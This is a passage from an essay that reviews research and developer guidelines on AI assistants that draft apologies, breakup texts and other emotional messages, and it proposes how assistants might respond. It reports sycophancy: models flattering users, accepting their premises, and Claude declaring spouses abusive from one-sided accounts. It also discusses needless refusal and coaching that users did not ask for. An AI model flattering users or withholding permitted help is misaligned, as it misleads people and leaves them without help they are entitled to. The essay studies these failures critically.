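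People considered the AI more trustworthy than the human advisers, by 0.92 standard deviations. The AI was also more sycophantic. It affirmed the plans of 87% of the people it advised, compared with 47% for human advisers. Yet average donations did not differ statistically significantly: they were £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice.

This shows that people can like and trust advice that doesn't change what they do. But when advisers suggested an amount, the AI and the humans suggested nearly the same one, about £36, so there was little reason for the two groups to differ. The estimates are also imprecise. By a rough calculation from the published figures, talking to the AI could have lowered donations by as much as £10 or raised them by about £1. A four-minute chat about a charity is also very different from weeks of discussing a sister,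 especially since whether someone apologises depends heavily on whether they think they did wrong.

The experiment also shows that people aren't reliable critics. The human advisers challenged the other person's plan in only about 3% of conversations, and the AI never did. These advisers were strangers with no reason to risk an argument. A close friend might be more honest, but some friends in the breakup interviews kept their dislike of a boyfriend to themselves.

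### Judging someone who isn't there

A friend who hears about a quarrel has often met both people. An assistant usually has only the user's account, perhaps with some of the other person's messages that the user chose to share. Even an honest account may leave out a great deal, since a man can't describe how his tone sounded to his wife or report what she was thinking.

Sharma and colleagues found that other people's thoughts and feelings were the most common subject of potential reality distortion. In one group of conversations, Claude treated glances, emojis and the timing of texts as proof that someone was in love with the user, sometimes giving a percentage. In another, it declared spouses manipulative or abusive after hearing only one side, using phrases like "100% certain". When some users objected that things were more complicated, Claude typically answered that they were playing down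 the abuse, so anything they said in the spouse's defence would seem to confirm the charge.

These summaries show how a judgement can become firmer when someone keeps asking, but not how Claude usually answers, because the software had already flagged the conversations. In most conversations with potential reality distortion, the problem got worse over time, and users commonly built on what Claude had just confirmed. If Claude tells a woman that her husband is a narcissist, she may start noticing and reporting whatever fits. Each new answer then seems to support the last, although all of them depend on her account.

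We can estimate how little such a verdict is worth. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 AI models, now outdated, on posts from the Reddit forum, and found that they supported the poster in 51% of cases where readers had judged the poster wrong. Suppose these models support people who are in the right 90% of the time, which is an invented figure. If a man is equally likely to be right or wrong about a quarrel, an answer in his favour should raise his confidence from 50% to

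0.90 / (0.90 + 0.51) = 0.64

or 64%. If the models supported everyone who asked, the figure would stay at 50%. His wife could describe the same quarrel to the same assistant and get an answer in her favour. Asking ten times wouldn't help either of them much, because every answer would rest on the same story.

Maier and colleagues object that the Reddit comparison makes AI look worse than it is, since people on that forum tend to be argumentative. Cheng and colleagues report similar results with paid participants as judges. The Reddit readers also heard only the poster's side of the story. If most of them still thought the poster behaved badly, hearing from the other person would probably not make the poster look better.

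In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. Participants still often described the sycophantic AI as "objective" or "fair". In one of the experiments with imagined conflicts, people who saw the AI as more objective were also more strongly influenced by its agreement. Users can therefore easily misuse an assistant's verdict as proof in an argument, since they may sincerely believe it is neutral.

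Reminding every user to consider the other side would create a different danger. A woman whose husband controls her money and reads her messages may have heard for years that she is exaggerating, and an assistant that asks her to imagine how he feels could make her doubt herself further. In a single conversation, her account may sound much like a description of an ordinary bad month in a marriage. The assistant can ask what happened and whether she feels safe, but it can't interview her husband, and suggesting that she talk to him could put her at risk.

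## What are assistants told to do, and what do they do?

An assistant's answer to a question about a relationship depends largely on how its developer trained it. Anthropic and OpenAI publish long documents describing how they want their models to behave. Their guidance on reliance and personal decisions is general, so readers have to do some interpretation to work out what a model should do when someone types "Write an apology to my sister."

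### Anthropic's test for reliance

Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude’s Constitution*, describe the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from Claude. The document dates from January, and Anthropic uses it in training. It lists five things Claude should consider about anyone it helps. For the woman who missed her sister's birthday dinner, they might be:

- Immediate desires. She wants an apology she can send.
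- Final goals. She wants her sister to start talking to her again.
- Background desiderata, meaning standards she hasn't mentioned. The apology should sound like her.
- Autonomy. It is up to her whether to write it herself.
- Wellbeing. Her long-term interests matter, as well as what she wants tonight.

The first four mostly favour writing the apology, perhaps after asking what happened. Askell and colleagues also warn that unhelpfulness is "never trivially 'safe'", so Claude would need a good reason to refuse.

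Concern for the person's wellbeing could favour coaching instead. Under the constitution's test, relying on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. The constitution's example is someone who asks for code and may not want to learn to write it. Claude should respond differently if the person has said they want to improve, or if it can reasonably infer that depending on Claude isn't in their interest.

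By this test, Claude should probably just write the apology if it knows nothing else about the sender. If she adds that she always makes excuses and wants to stop, Claude should help her find the words herself. The man who has Claude approve every text to his girlfriend may never say he wants to improve, but if he keeps asking anxious questions over a long period, Claude could reasonably infer that the checking is bad for him.

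The test is harder to apply to apologies than to code. Many people would be happy never to write code, but fewer would be happy never to write their own apologies. Claude also has to guess what the person would endorse, and it gets requests one at a time. The man might not mind having any one text checked, yet be dismayed to learn that he had 400 checked in a year. The passage doesn't specify whether Claude should judge the request or the habit, and Claude can judge the habit only if it has a record of his earlier requests.

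Askell and colleagues say that enabling someone's unhealthy patterns is harmful and that supporting their growth is caring, but they also call paternalism and moralising disrespectful. An adult who asked an assistant to write an apology and got a lesson in apologising might see the lesson as either support or paternalism.

The constitution leaves most such cases to Claude's judgement, partly because Anthropic thinks training on a narrow rule can have broad side effects. Its example is a rule to recommend professional help whenever someone discusses an emotional topic. If Claude learned to follow this rule even when it didn't help the person, it might also learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the people it talks to. A rule against writing an apology until the sender has tried to write one could have a similar effect.

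Claude has less guidance about the recipient. It should consider the wellbeing of people it isn't working for. In a negotiation, for example, it should be honest and considerate to the other side without representing their interests. That is a reason not to write an apology that manipulates the sister, but it doesn't settle whether Claude should mention that she might want to know who wrote it.

Businesses that build products on Claude can also change its behaviour within Anthropic's limits. Claude should generally follow their instructions if they plausibly have a legitimate business reason, even an unstated one. A dating app could presumably have Claude write opening lines, while a counselling service could limit it to asking questions.

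### OpenAI's rules on intent and agency

OpenAI published a new version of its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), its five core values are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, which seems to favour coaching. But OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation, and someone who asks an assistant to draft an apology presumably wants the assistant to write it.

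Mowshowitz (2026), in the newsletter post *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the passage of the Model Spec that comes closest to resolving this. OpenAI's example is a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise that possibility and help the user reflect, but it shouldn't guess what the user would conclude and act on that guess, because that would risk paternalism.

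In the apology case, this would let the model point out that one sentence sounds like an excuse, or ask whether the woman would rather write it herself. If she still wanted a draft, it should write one. Anthropic's test could lead to the same answer, but it gives more weight to Claude's own estimate of what she would endorse.

Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The angry email is arguably one of these examples, since many people have regretted sending an angry email and waiting does little harm. The answer is less clear for a drafted apology, because the woman may be glad she sent it and still wish, a year later, that she had learned to write her own.

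Another example in the new version does involve drafting. *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (Loupia, 2026) describes a user who asks ChatGPT to write to colleagues about changing restaurants. ChatGPT shouldn't mention the user's pregnancy, which they confided in another conversation. The concern is what the message might reveal, not that ChatGPT is writing it. It would also apply if the woman had once told ChatGPT what she really thinks of her sister's husband.

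*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that users and developers can change most of these defaults. So if the woman said "Just write it, no questions," she would probably get a draft. The model should also approach questions objectively unless someone asks it to take a side, and it shouldn't assume that they want agreement. If she asks whether she did anything wrong, it shouldn't say no just because she seems to want that answer.

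OpenAI was more specific about personal decisions in an August 2025 post, *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*. The company said that if someone asks whether to break up with their boyfriend, ChatGPT should ask questions and help them weigh the pros and cons rather than give an answer.

This covers the decision to break up but not the writing of the breakup message. ChatGPT could decline to tell a woman whether to leave her boyfriend, then write the text for her once she had decided. That is reasonable if she knows what she wants, but people sometimes work out what they want by trying to write the message. Refusing to answer could also harm a woman whose boyfriend hits her. She needs to hear that she is in danger rather than get a balanced list of his good and bad points.

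In 2025, Google's guidance for its Gemini app was much shorter. It prioritized following the user's directions, within limits on harmful content. By that standard, Gemini should simply write the apology. The guidance had no equivalent of Anthropic's test for whether someone would endorse their reliance on the assistant.

### How do models answer questions about a partner?

These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave. OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude might not always live up to its constitution, so finding out what the models do requires testing them.

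In *Sweet Talkers*, Choi, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested how GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash answered 2,400 requests for romantic advice. The requests came from 300 problems based on social media posts, such as jealousy that persists despite a partner's reassurance. They phrased each problem in four ways, including as a question and as an instruction, and then wrote a second version of each phrasing that assumed the user was right. Both models answered every request and then a follow-up such as "Are you sure?", which produced 9,600 answers.

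The researchers scored the answers for four things. The percentages below are averages across all eight versions of the requests.

| What the answer did | GPT-5 Mini, first answer → follow-up | Gemini 3 Flash, first answer → follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Gave excessive reassurance | 55% → 39% | 55% → 52% |
| Was vague where firm guidance was needed | 68% → 54% | 31% → 16% |
| Accepted the user's premises | 69% → 81% | 50% → 59% |
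| Challenged the user's position | 22% → 17% | 34% → 34% |

Whether the user asked a question or gave an instruction made no consistent difference. Whether the prompt assumed the user was right seemed to matter more, at least for GPT-5 Mini. After the follow-up, it accepted the user's premises in 95% of cases with prompts that assumed the user was right, compared with 67% for the original versions. Gemini 3 Flash showed no such gap on average.

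We can't be confident that asking "Are you sure?" makes these models more likely to accept the user's premises, or that wording a request as if the user is right does. Choi and colleagues also had AI models score the answers, and chose Claude 3 Haiku as the best judge of whether an answer accepted the premises. By its scores, acceptance fell after "Are you sure?", from 67% to 63% for GPT-5 Mini and from 47% to 38% for Gemini 3 Flash. By the same scores, GPT-5 Mini accepted premises less often when the request assumed the user was right, at 58% compared with 68%.

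A low rate of challenging users isn't necessarily a failure either. In one problem, the user was afraid to commit to a partner after an ex had broken their heart, which leaves little to challenge. The researchers also limited answers to 100 tokens, or roughly 75 words, so there was little room to both reassure someone and question their assumptions.

The fall in reassurance is still relevant because anxious users often ask the same question again. When the researchers questioned its advice about jealousy, GPT-5 Mini said it wasn't "absolutely sure" and could only give general guidance. That is better than repeating the reassurance more firmly. But the researchers asked only one follow-up, while some of the Claude users described earlier asked the same thing in up to 200 exchanges.

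OpenAI and Google have both released newer generations of models than these. Choi and colleagues caution that even an update to the same model could change the results.

### Do assistants support people's ability to act for themselves?

Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) developed a broader test, *HumanAgencyBench*, of whether assistants support people's control over their own lives. An AI model simulates users' requests, and another scores the assistant's answers. The test covers six things:

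- asking clarifying questions
- avoiding attempts to manipulate the user's values
- correcting misinformation
- leaving important decisions to the user
- encouraging learning
- keeping social boundaries

Support for agency was low to moderate overall and varied a lot between companies. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding value manipulation. More capable models didn't consistently do better. The models date from 2025 or earlier and are no longer their developers' leading models.

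A single score for agency would be misleading because the six things it would combine can conflict. If someone asks an assistant to write an apology, a clarifying question about what happened would probably improve the draft, but encouraging them to learn might mean not writing one. That could impose a value on someone who only wants to end a quarrel. The test also relies on an AI model's view of what supports agency, and it doesn't measure whether anyone later became more capable.

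Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Gives Advice*, had GPT-4o and GPT-5 answer 50 posts from a Reddit forum on self-discipline. People who give advice in their work, such as teachers, counsellors and fitness coaches, rated these answers alongside popular human replies without knowing the source. They ranked both models' answers above even the top-voted human reply, and by a wider margin when they considered long-term benefit.

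The older GPT-4o scored better than GPT-5 on everything except sycophancy, so a newer model can be less sycophantic without giving advice that people prefer. OpenAI has since replaced both as its leading models. The judges could only predict long-term benefit, because nobody checked whether the advice helped the people who asked for it.

In a second study, the researchers tried different ways to improve the answers. Having an AI revise a human's reply reliably made it better, and these replies ranked best overall. Readers were also less likely to suspect AI when a person had written the first version. This is encouraging for someone who writes their own message before asking an assistant to improve it, but the study's replies were advice to strangers about self-discipline, which is very different from an apology.

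The researchers also asked 148 undergraduates what kind of AI they would want to talk to about a personal problem. Many preferred a friend-like AI or an ordinary chatbot to a structured, coach-like one. A company that had its assistant act as a coach for everyone would probably disappoint some users, even if they learned more. Users' preferences are also an imperfect guide because people gave above-average ratings to conversations in which Claude could have taken over their judgement.

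None of these tests gave a model a plain request for a personal message and recorded whether it wrote a draft, asked a question or coached the sender. The records of Claude scripting entire romances show that it writes drafts, but not how often it offers something else first. A test could give each model a request for an apology from three senders: one who asks only for the message, one who wants to get better at apologising, and one making their tenth request that week. If all three got the same draft, the developers' rules about reliance would be having little effect.

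### Do written principles change behaviour?

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) provides some evidence that principles can influence behaviour in situations that training didn't cover. In experiments on older Claude models, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The model's own misbehaviour in a test with fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, although the test situations were very different from those in training. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well also helped.

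Training the model directly on cases like those in the test was less useful, because it improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. If the same is true of personal messages, showing Claude thousands of requests for apologies might teach it to handle those requests without teaching it why someone might want to write their own. It could then coach a user through writing an apology but script every message another user sends to a romantic partner.

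That is speculation, because the experiments concerned serious misbehaviour, which is usually easier to recognise than unwanted reliance. It is fine for Claude to write an apology for most people who ask, but to follow the constitution, it has to work out from a few sentences who would rather learn to write their own.

### Features that write and features that teach

An assistant's design also influences how people use it, whatever the model's principles. Suggested replies appear before the user has typed anything, so the easiest way to answer is to send words the user didn't write. In May 2025, Google announced smart replies for Gmail that draw on a user's earlier emails and files to match their usual tone. This could make it harder for recipients to recognise a suggestion as AI, but the sender would have no more part in deciding what to say than with the older suggestions.

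Some dating apps have built tools that leave more of the work to the user. In January 2025, Hinge introduced an AI feature that comments on people's answers to profile questions, for instance by suggesting more detail, but doesn't write the answers for them. A few months later, Tinder released a game in which people rehearsed flirting aloud with an AI character and got feedback. Both tools are for the earliest stage of dating, when a bad answer does little harm, and are not much help with harder conversations, such as explaining to a partner of ten years why you lied about money.

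The clearest examples of coaching come from education. OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT in July 2025 that guides students with questions and hints instead of giving them the answer straight away. Anthropic had introduced a similar mode in April, in a version of Claude for universities, and opened it to all users in August. Google added one to Gemini the same month. The maths experiment in Turkey suggests that giving hints instead of answers could prevent some of the harm from relying on AI.

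A student who gets tired of hints can turn these modes off. The woman could turn on study mode before writing to her sister, but she would first have to think of an apology as something to study.

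## How should an assistant answer a request for an emotional message?

Few people who want to apologise to a sister will turn on a study mode, so an ordinary assistant has to choose how much of the work to do. For most first requests about a personal message that matters, the assistant should probably ask one or two questions and then write a draft from the answers. A good draft needs those details, and giving them makes the sender think about what happened. Nobody has tested this approach against the alternatives in real relationships, so the case for it is partly inference.

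### Six possible answers

Education researchers call the choice between helping and holding back the "assistance dilemma", a term that *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) applies to AI. An assistant asked for an emotional message has at least six options.

| Answer | What it costs the sender | What it may teach | Evidence that it teaches this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft at once | Very little time, but the text may be generic or wrong | Little, unless the sender studies or rewrites it | Direct, from everyday writing tasks: the improvement didn't last when people next wrote alone |
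| Ask one or two questions, then draft | A minute or two | Working out what to say before choosing the words | Inference |
| Ask for a rough version and comment on it | More time, and the discomfort of starting | Spotting and fixing one's own mistakes | Direct, from text conversations with AI characters, tested the same day |
| Offer an outline to fill in | More time, and perhaps a stiff message | A structure to reuse | Inference from therapy worksheets |
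| Rehearse the conversation | Ten minutes or more, and some nerves | Responding to what the other person says | Direct, from one small trial, tested the same day |
| Decline | The help the sender asked for | Probably nothing | Inference |

Bui, Salavath and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Without Taking Over*, came closest to comparing questions with ready-made wording. They had 401 people spend at least 15 minutes writing either a letter of gratitude or a private reflection on what they were grateful for. For half, an AI suggested how to continue whenever they paused for about a second. After one person typed "Dear Baba, I just wanted to start off by saying", it suggested "thank you for always being there for me." The others got questions instead, such as how a friendship had affected their enjoyment of a hobby, and had to choose their own words.

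People who got suggested wording found the system easier to use, and their mood improved more. People who got questions gave themselves more of the credit for the text, and 12% said the AI had made them think more deeply, compared with 2% of the others. But when each kind of writing was analysed separately, the difference in credit was statistically significant only for the private reflections, not for the letters, and a second measure of ownership showed no difference. The two groups were about equally confident in their writing afterwards.

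This is modest support for asking questions. Letter writers accepted only about 12% of the suggestions, so the experiment compared questions with occasional phrases, not with finished drafts. It also had no group without AI help and didn't test whether participants could later write on their own.

*Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026) tested stronger versions of both approaches, but with only 24 people, who wrote short essays about public issues. Participants wrote alone, with an ordinary chatbot, and with six chatbots designed to make them do more of the work. One of these asked for the writer's own attempt before commenting and adding ideas, and another only asked questions.

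| How people wrote | Feeling that the text was theirs (1 to 5) | How much they could recall later in the session |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 2.0 | 38% |
| Own attempt first, then AI | 3.0 | No clear improvement |
| AI that only asked questions | 4.3 | 78% |
| Alone | 4.7 | 88% |

Recall matters for an apology because the sister may phone and ask what the sender meant. But the chatbot that only asked questions roughly doubled writing time, from about three minutes to six, and people took longer on average with each of the six chatbots than with no AI. One participant already knew what to argue and was frustrated to get more questions instead of supporting facts. The chatbot that first asked for the writer's own attempt raised frustration the least.

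An assistant that gives the user sentences to send is still drafting the message, even if it's called a coach. In *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), a study of professional writing with 176 people, AI help reduced participants' sense of ownership even when it came from a coaching persona.

Commenting on a person's rough draft has the best evidence for building skill, which comes from the empathy trial by Kumar and colleagues. *PeerPen* (2026) describes a tool that suggests changes to particular passages in supportive replies people have written to strangers online. Two users wanted to explain what they were trying to say before the tool suggested anything, which is another reason to ask a question first.

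The drawback is that the sender has to start alone. Li and colleagues found that AI help during writing made replying to objectionable posts less mentally and emotionally taxing. They didn't expect the same from help that came only after a first draft, since the writer would already have struggled through it.

An outline is useful for people who like to work at their own pace. In *Does AI Coaching Prepare us for Workplace Negotiations?* (2025), some people preparing for a negotiation preferred a handbook to a conversation with an AI because the handbook gave them more control. In *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* (Liu and Ishfaq, 2026), a woman said in an interview that she was learning the structure of the AI's suggestions for disagreeing with her family "by heart", without copying them, but nobody tested whether she could use that structure.

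Rehearsal makes the most sense when the sender will have to talk to the person. *'Chat was my backbone'* (Bekele, 2026) describes how Rebecca, 24, used ChatGPT to work out what to say to her boyfriend as their relationship was ending. She says this helped her tell him, "You can't tell me my emotions aren't real." Julie Carpenter, a researcher quoted in the same article, warns that scripts developed with AI may fail with a real person. An assistant that plays the other person should therefore vary its reactions and sometimes not forgive the user.

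People learn the least when an assistant declines their sincere request, and someone who is stuck may then send nothing. An assistant should decline only when the message itself would harm someone.

### What should change the answer?

The request itself is the best guide to whether someone wants coaching ("How do I apologise?") or a draft ("Write an apology"). A general preference they set months ago is less reliable. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), people said that urgency mattered most in deciding whether they wanted AI to draft an email, but in their actual choices it mattered least, and the effort of writing the email mattered most.

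The kind of message matters too. Readers in the study by Nakano and colleagues said AI was out of place in apologies and in letters of thanks or encouragement. An assistant can simply write a text about who is collecting a cousin from the airport. But a message can seem logistical and also be emotional, such as telling your mother that you won't be home for Christmas.

Wan and Hwang found that people accept AI wording less readily in close relationships, and that the other help they want depends on the situation. After a quarrel, participants wanted help understanding what had happened and some emotional support before any suggestions. When they were planning a surprise, they just wanted ideas, so an assistant's questions are less welcome then than after a quarrel.

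An assistant can tell little from how often someone asks for help unless it also knows what they do between requests. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who put more independent effort into logic puzzles gained more skill, but how often they asked an AI for help made no detectable difference. By analogy, a woman who writes five messages herself and asks for comments on each may be learning a lot. It is more worrying if she asks five times for a new version of the same apology, especially if nothing has happened between requests.

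A user who keeps checking the message, or fears that one wrong word will cause a disaster, may be anxious. The assistant should then offer support without promising that all will be well. This advice is an inference from research on reassurance seeking, which we are applying to ordinary users, and the assistant shouldn't suggest a diagnosis. If someone mentions suicide or is frightened of the recipient, the assistant should address that before helping with the message.

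For some people with a disability or a language barrier, drafting the message is the right answer every time. If a man says that he has aphasia or is writing in his third language, the assistant should believe him and shouldn't plan to reduce its help, because practice may not remove the difficulty. It can still ask what he wants to say.

### An apology for missing a wedding

Suppose a woman types, "Write an apology to my sister for missing her wedding." The assistant knows nothing else about her. It could reply:

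> I can help with that. Why did you miss it, and what do you think hurt her most? Rough answers are fine, and I'll turn them into a draft. I can also write something short now if you'd prefer.

An assistant that wrote the apology immediately would have to invent a reason or give a vague one. The two questions avoid this and also make her think about her sister. The reply doesn't mention personal growth, and she can skip the questions.

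Experts quoted in ABC News' *AI chatbots are helping people talk with dating partners* (2026) give similar advice, based on professional opinion rather than tests. Jules White of Vanderbilt University suggests telling a chatbot to ask questions one at a time until it knows enough. The dating coach Erika Ettin wants people to think for themselves before they consult AI, and would let it only proofread.

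The woman answers that she went on a work trip, told herself her sister wouldn't mind, and didn't even call on the day. The assistant writes:

> I'm sorry I missed your wedding. I put a work trip first and told myself you wouldn't mind, and then I didn't even call. I'd love to hear about the day if you ever want to tell me.
>
> The last sentence is my guess. If it isn't true, you could cut it or replace it with what you'd like to do.

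Most of the message's content comes from her. The assistant doesn't add that she cried all weekend, because she didn't say so, and it tells her which one detail it made up. This approach rests on an inference from philosophical arguments about apology, since she can only commit herself to something she has noticed and means.

Her sister replies that she is still hurt. Over the next two weeks the woman asks for help with three more messages, and the assistant can do a little less each time. For the second request, it might ask her to write the opening sentence, then write the rest itself. For the third, it could comment on a draft she has written, and for the fourth it might ask only whether she has said what she means. If she gets stuck, it should give more help again.

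On her fifth request, she asks for yet another apology, although her sister hasn't written again. The assistant could say:

> She said she's still hurt, and you've answered that. Is there something you haven't told her yet, or is the waiting the hard part? If there's more to say, you can type it as roughly as you like and I'll point out anything that sounds like an excuse. The best line in your first message, "I didn't even call", came from you.

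This reply is about the messages rather than her habits. "This is your fifth request" would be accurate but sound like an accusation. The question helps distinguish a message she needs to write from one that would mainly relieve her own worry, and perhaps burden her sister. The assistant doesn't predict that her sister will forgive her or tell her what she has to do. Sharma and colleagues classed "You need to confront them immediately" as advice that bypasses the user's own judgement.

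The last sentence gives her credit she has earned. By analogy with the vitamin pill experiment, this could help her feel able to write without the assistant. If she says she can't face writing anything, the assistant should write two plain sentences for her.

The evidence for fading is weak, as the research on tutoring showed, but some users like the idea. Liu and Ishfaq's 17 participants were in their early twenties and had mild or moderate symptoms of anxiety or depression. One wanted the AI to "take the training wheels off" and slowly step away. Another thought it should perhaps stop answering if someone kept asking the same question. However, the scenario they discussed already included the aim of needing AI less over time, so the study can't show how many people would have wanted this unprompted.

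Now suppose that in her very first request the woman had added, "Just the text, no questions." The assistant should write it:

> I'm sorry I missed your wedding. I should have been there, and I understand if you're angry with me.
>
> I haven't given a reason because I don't know yours.

The apology is short because the assistant has almost nothing true to put in it. In the note, the assistant tells her what is missing without asking her to do anything, since she may be exhausted, or may have thought about this for a week and want a neutral starting point. If she kept asking for only the text, the assistant could offer once, after the draft, to comment on a version of her own.

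### Is unrequested coaching paternalistic?

An assistant should tell users about a risk they may have missed and then respect their choice, because they have to live with the consequences. The guidelines in *SIGMA* (2026), a paper on training AI models from written principles, support this approach. Unrequested help can also feel like an intrusion. In *Towards Cognitive Process-Aware Proactive Writing Support* (2026), one writer welcomed suggestions about phrasing but said that unrequested ideas felt as if "my territory was invaded". *Position* (2026) adds that heavy-handed guidance can provoke people into resisting it.

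The approach above addresses much of this objection. The questions help the assistant write the draft she asked for, and she can refuse to answer them and still get it. An immediate draft also influences what people say, since many will send whatever appears first. *Position* argues on similar grounds that simply following each prompt isn't the same as supporting someone's autonomy.

Even so, asking a question because it may be good for her is a nudge she didn't ask for. No trial has shown that people who answer such questions later apologise better without help. Such evidence would strengthen the case for asking, and its absence is a reason to make coaching easy to refuse. Respecting each refusal may leave an anxious person no better off, but an assistant can't do much about that without overriding an adult's choice based on a guess.

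### Will people switch to a less careful tool?

Some people will probably switch to another app if an assistant responds to their request with questions. Chen and Gero's participants looked for ways around the obstacles, even though they were paid to take part in the study. When a chatbot required prompts of at least 20 words, one person padded a request with strings of repeated letters. A woman who gets questions at midnight can open another app in seconds, and that app may agree that her sister is overreacting.

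An assistant can reduce this risk by asking only for what will visibly improve the message. Asking "What do you think hurt her most?" can improve the draft, whereas a compulsory reflection exercise mostly delays it. But nobody seems to have measured how many people leave an assistant because it asks questions, or what they use instead. Since many people prefer a sycophantic chatbot, a company that wants to keep its users may hesitate to take the risk. It could keep those users by copying the least careful tool, but it would then lose the benefit of being careful.

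### What if the assistant can't remember?

An assistant that doesn't remember past conversations will treat a user's fifth request like the first. It can partly make up for this by asking, "Have you already sent her anything?" This is a natural question before writing an apology, and an honest answer will show most of the pattern. The assistant can also check the current conversation for earlier requests, since some anxious users repeat themselves there. But someone who is embarrassed about asking again can start a new chat and leave out the history.

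Memory would solve that problem but create others. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) points out that telling a chatbot something once doesn't give it open-ended permission to raise it again. A woman who in June described her panic about the wedding may not want to hear about it in October, when she asks for help with a birthday card.

Personalisation can also lead people to rely more on an assistant's drafts. In *AI Personalization Paradox* (2026), one group got writing help based on passages they had highlighted while reading. They relied on the AI more and edited less than people without this feature, and felt less ownership of the result (3.7 compared with 4.8). An assistant that remembers someone's old messages might have a similar effect, though this is an inference from a reading and writing task.

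A better use of memory may be to let people see their own patterns. P05, a participant in Liu and Ishfaq's study, liked the idea of a chatbot pointing out that he had raised the same problem several times. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that feedback prompting people to think about how they used AI led them to give it less of their work. An optional page showing users how many messages they had written themselves that month would give them similar feedback.

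### When someone is leaving an abusive partner

A woman who needs to get away from a violent boyfriend shouldn't have to practise her wording first, but writing her breakup text at once can also be dangerous. The *Breakup planning guide*, a safety handout on a New York college's website, describes the time during and after a breakup as the most dangerous in an unhealthy relationship. It advises people to tell several others before they break up with an abusive partner. A text written right away could start that period before anyone else knows about the breakup.

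If there are signs of danger, the assistant should therefore stop coaching, explain this risk in a sentence or two, and suggest contacting a domestic violence hotline or advocate. If she has to send something immediately, it should write a short message that doesn't mention where she is going or who is helping her. The warning follows the safety handout, but the advice on wording is an inference. The assistant shouldn't urge her to meet him in person or ask her to consider how he feels.

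Assistants haven't been reliable at this. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them on questions about partners who use technology to spy on or harass people. Two were general assistants, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, and two were built for abuse survivors. The prompts stressed safety, yet 60% of the answers left out critical safety warnings. Some of the 114 survivors surveyed worried that the answers ignored the risk that the abuser would escalate. Newer models may do better, and the questions were about technology rather than breakup messages, but the result is a good reason to refer people to trained advocates.

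The conversation itself can also be a risk. *The Safety Net Survivor’s Guide to AI*, from NNEDV, a US network of organisations against domestic violence, warns that most AI tools store what people tell them and that some share it. A partner who knows the user's password may also be able to read the conversation.

Recognising who is in danger is harder. Many women in this situation will type only "short breakup text", and asking everyone whether they are safe could seem alarming or become a formality. Before writing any breakup message, an assistant can reasonably ask, "Is there anything about how he might react that I should know?" This gives her a chance to say that she is afraid. She may still answer no if she doesn't trust the assistant or if he is in the room.

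### What about the recipient?

The woman may paste her sister's messages into the conversation, although her sister never agreed to be part of it. Researchers call this interdependent privacy, because one person's privacy depends on what others share. *IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) tested eight older, freely downloadable models on 97 invented situations of this kind, such as sharing a group chat. Six of the models recognised more than 90% of the time that the information belonged to several people, but these scores are less impressive because the correct answer was always yes. Seven models scored below 74% at identifying the other people affected, and five scored below 77% at recognising that sharing was inappropriate, although it was inappropriate in every case.

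An assistant may need more of the recipient's information to give better advice. In the ABC News article, Liesel Sharabi of Arizona State University recommends giving a chatbot as much information as possible from both sides of a disagreement, so that its answer is less one-sided. The sender can usually do this without pasting in a year of messages. One of Liu and Ishfaq's participants replaces names with "person A and person B". The assistant can ask only for the lines that matter and keep the sister's secrets out of drafts to anyone else. If she mentioned that her new marriage is already in trouble, that shouldn't appear in a message to their aunt. But someone who is trying to work out whether a partner's messages are threatening may need to share them in full.

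The recipient also has an interest in a fair hearing. Another of Liu and Ishfaq's participants didn't want the AI to make the other person "feel like a villain". The assistant can offer more than one reading of an ambiguous text and admit that it has heard only one side. Some recipients may even welcome the sender's use of AI. Kelly, whom Wan and Hwang interviewed, nearly cried when she discovered that her mother had asked an AI how to talk to her, because her mother was trying so hard to get closer. Kelly used AI for the same purpose, so daughters who don't might be less touched.

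Some senders want to control the recipient. In *Invisible No More*, McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues (2026) warn that chatbots can give people detailed, personalised help with harassment and stalking. They reviewed more than 2,300 studies and found only 12 that addressed chatbots and violence against women and girls, so nobody knows how often this happens. An abusive man may also ask for something that looks harmless, such as a moving apology to a girlfriend who has just left him.

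The assistant should refuse to write threats, invented emergencies, lines meant to make someone doubt their own memory, or messages that get around a block. It can offer to help with an honest version instead, unless the recipient has asked the sender to stop writing. Even a sincere apology is then unwanted contact, and the most the assistant should do is help the sender write a letter to keep rather than send. This rule is more practical than one possible broader test, which is whether the message would still work if the recipient knew why each line was there. "If you loved me, you'd answer tonight" would fail that test, but taken literally, so would many sincere love letters, since people think less of a warm message once they know that an AI wrote it.
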